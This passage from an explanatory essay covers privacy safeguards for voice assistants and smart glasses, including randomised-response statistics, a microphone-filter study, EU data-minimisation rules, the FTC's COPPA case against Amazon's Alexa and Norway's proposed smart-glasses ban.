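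Neither method would find every problem. An engineer would probably not have thought to synthesise the sound of a zip, which one contractor said often woke Siri. To find such triggers, a company needs recordings from real homes, which it could get from paid volunteers. If 100 households ran a recorder for ten hours a day for two weeks, the company would have 14,000 hours of sound. A detector that makes one mistake per week (168 hours) of sound would make about 83 mistakes, which is enough to measure its error rate but perhaps not to train a better detector. The volunteers would know they were being recorded and would have to tell their guests.

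A company can also collect statistics in place of clips. Apple says that it may use "privacy-preserving techniques" to collect data from people who share their device analytics. One technique of this kind is randomised response. Suppose the company wants to know how many speakers woke by mistake yesterday. Each speaker flips a virtual coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it flips again and answers yes or no at random. If p is the true share of speakers that woke by mistake, the share answering yes is

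y = p/2 + 1/4, so p = 2y − 1/2.

If 30% of speakers report yes, the company can estimate that 10% woke by mistake. It learns little about any one home, because only a quarter of the speakers that reported yes had actually woken by mistake. The company learns how often the detector fails, but not which sounds cause the failures.

### Removing identifying details

A speaker can be identified from the account, the voice or the words, although companies often defend human review by saying that reviewers do not know whose clip they are hearing. Google's serial numbers hid only the account, so journalists could still trace people from what they had said. Meta changes the pitch to disguise the voice, but this leaves the words intact, and anyone who knew the size of the change could reverse it.

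Turning speech into text removes the voice completely, and software can then search the text for names and numbers. It will miss some identifying details. For example, "my sister at the bakery on Mill Lane" names no one, but many people in a village would know from it who is speaking.

According to CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*, which summarises a draft of the guidelines, European regulators accept anonymisation as an alternative to deleting voice data, but they want companies to check first that nobody can identify the voice. Replacing the speaker's name with a serial number does not pass that test, so the company must still meet all its obligations to the speaker under data protection law.

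### A filter in front of the microphone

An owner who does not trust the company could filter what the speaker hears. In *The Smart² Speaker Blocker*, Olade, Champion and colleagues (2019) sealed an Echo Dot's microphone in soundproof material together with a small loudspeaker. A separate computer with no internet connection listened to the room, turned each phrase into text, checked it against the owner's rules and played the allowed phrases to the Echo through the loudspeaker. A filter on the owner's internet connection would not work well because the speaker encrypts what it sends, so the filter could block the traffic but not read it.

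The owner could set the filter to block any phrase containing a word such as "password", or to block everything for ten minutes after a word such as "girlfriend". In one mode, the filter passed on only phrases that began with the wake word. In another, it replaced the owner's voice with a synthetic one.

Twenty-five people in ten homes used the filter for two weeks. The researchers report that it blocked 91.8% of sensitive phrases. Of the 1,121 phrases they counted, it blocked 959 and missed 92, which leaves 70 unexplained. If it missed those too, it blocked about 86%. A phrase counted as sensitive only if it contained a word from the owner's list, so a quarrel without any listed words did not count. The study also provides little evidence about accidental recordings, because 17 people switched on the wake-word mode but the researchers recorded no instance of it blocking anything.

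The most popular mode, used by all but one participant, cut off the sound when people raised their voices. Several participants said that family arguments were among the most private things in their homes and that they hated the idea of strangers overhearing them. In the year the study was published, many owners learned that strangers could overhear them.

The filter added about a fifth of a second of processing, plus the time to replay the request. It also required a small PC and a soundproof box, so it remains a prototype that few households would copy. To check the results, the researchers sent sound from the participants' homes to Google's online transcription service, although the filter was meant to prevent roughly this kind of sharing.

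### Duties under European law

The European Union's GDPR requires a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a rule known as data minimisation, and to keep the data no longer than that purpose requires. Both duties apply even when the owner consents. If an owner agrees to let a company use her recordings to answer her requests, the company still may not keep them for ten years, because it does not need them that long to answer her.

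The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied these rules to voice assistants in *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). The guidelines are not law, but the national regulators who make up the Board enforce the GDPR and can fine companies. The Board distinguishes four purposes: carrying out requests, improving the software, recognising people by voice, and building profiles for advertising or personalised content. Human review counts as improving the software, as Lexgo notes in its summary. A company can rely on its contract with the user to carry out requests, but generally needs consent for the other three purposes.

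The law lets someone ask for the weather without answering a consent question, but requires consent for uses she might not expect. A second law, the e-Privacy Directive, leads to the same result by requiring a company to get consent before it stores information on a user's device or reads it from there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for.

Accidental recordings fit badly into this scheme because nobody made a request. The Board wants a company that discovers one, for example during a quality check, to confirm that it has a valid legal ground for each use of the recording or else delete it. This protects the couple whose bedroom speaker turned on by accident, even if they never find out. But if the quality check involves a person listening to the clip, the duty begins only after that person has heard it.

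The Board also criticised assistants that keep data until the user deletes it, as Amazon's and Google's did in early 2019. It asked designers to consider:

- filtering out background voices, so that the device records only the user
- whether each function really needs a registered user
- keeping the assistant's account separate from services such as email and video, because a combined privacy policy is too long to be clear.

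Recording only the user would help guests most, but it is hard to do because the device has to recognise the user's voice. That takes a voice profile, which is biometric data that the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. Apple faced the same problem with Siri Recap.

### American enforcement

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The FTC relies mainly on its power to stop "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people, so a deception claim would be hard to bring against a maker that promised nothing about its recordings. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An owner can avoid accidental recordings by muting her speaker, but a guest who does not know about the speaker cannot, so the unfairness test may protect bystanders better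 than owners.

Children have stronger protection. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and its rules, a service aimed at children under 13 needs a parent's consent to collect their data, and may not keep the data longer than reasonably necessary even if the parent agrees. In May 2023 the government accused Amazon of breaking these rules with Alexa. According to the FTC's summary of the complaint, Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and even then failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children.

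The deception charge concerned Amazon's repeated assurances that users could delete their recordings. Reading those assurances carefully would have left a parent worse informed than not reading them at all.

Amazon agreed to a permanent injunction as well as the $25 million penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to the privacy group EPIC (2023), so the penalty came to about $31 a child. The injunction's conditions probably matter more than the money. Amazon had to delete inactive child accounts, and it may not use recordings to create or improve any product once a customer has asked it to delete them. This may not stop Amazon from benefiting from recordings it has already used.

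Enforcement was slow. Campaign groups complained to the FTC in 2019, four years before Amazon had to change its practices. A child who got an Alexa profile at six could have been ten by then.

### Bans in particular places

Minimisation rules limit what a company may do with sound or pictures after a device has captured them. Banning the device from a place prevents it from capturing them there, so bystanders do not have to notice an indicator light, know what it means or ask anyone to stop. Courts in the United States and elsewhere have started to ban smart glasses from courtrooms, TechSpot reported in October 2026.

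On 5 October 2026 Norway's government proposed the first national ban on camera-equipped glasses. The temporary ban would cover parks, beaches, museums, shopping centres, schools, daycare centres, healthcare facilities, gyms and public events, but not private use, according to Slashdot's *Norway Plans Temporary Ban on Smart Glasses* (2026). Fortune's headline, *Norway floats temporary but total ban on AI glasses* (2026), overstates the plan by calling the ban "total". ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026) more accurately describes it as covering "certain public spaces". The plan still needed to go to parliament.

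McNeal (2026) writes in *The first national ban on smart glasses could happen soon* that the government wants time to decide which devices to cover and whether to make the rules permanent. Choosing the devices will be difficult. A rule about cameras would not affect a watch that summarises conversations, even though a patient in a waiting room may care more about who hears her symptoms than who sees her face. A rule about microphones would cover every phone in the room. A ban also works only if people can recognise the device, and smart glasses increasingly look like ordinary glasses.

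### When a rule overrides a choice

Each of these rules prevents something that some people would choose. A woman whose memory is failing might want her watch to keep full recordings, with names attached, but Apple does not let her. MacRumors concluded in *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), after two weeks of testing, that the privacy safeguards limit the feature's usefulness. A reader commenting on Tsai's *Audio Intelligence* (2026), a collection of reactions to the watch, argued that people who miss things in conversation would benefit from reading them. A blind visitor to a Norwegian museum might want her glasses to read the labels aloud. The objection is that if informed adults accept the risks, neither a regulator nor a designer should decide for them. Solove had the same worry in mind when he called consent a dilemma.

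The objection is strongest when a rule protects only the person who wants to give the protection up, and few of these rules do.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Can the owner set it aside? |
|---|---|---|
| Siri Recap summaries expire within a week | The wearer and the people she talked to | Yes, by saving them |
| Siri Recap keeps no sound | The wearer and the people she talked to | No, but she can buy another recorder |
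| EU data minimisation | Everyone in the recording | No, though she can agree to an additional purpose |
| COPPA's limit on keeping recordings | Children | No |
| Norway's proposed ban | People in the listed places | No, but she can use the glasses privately |

The woman with the failing memory would also be recording her friends, so her consent settles only part of the question. Her friends might well agree to be recorded, and a good rule would let them. The Norwegian government has said it will look into "socially beneficial uses" during the ban, and an exemption for disabled people would be an obvious result. A blind visitor could reasonably object to waiting for it.

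Most people who tapped "Agree" on a smart speaker had not decided to let strangers hear their accidental recordings, so a rule against it would not override a choice they had made. A company can offer a separate opt-in for the few who do want to contribute their recordings.

Buyers in an unregulated market do not always get what they choose. Echo owners who switched on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" had found an obscure setting and accepted a less capable assistant, which made their preference clear. Amazon overrode that choice with two weeks' notice. A law requiring speakers to process simple requests at home would have protected it, though other customers might have faced higher prices or fewer features.
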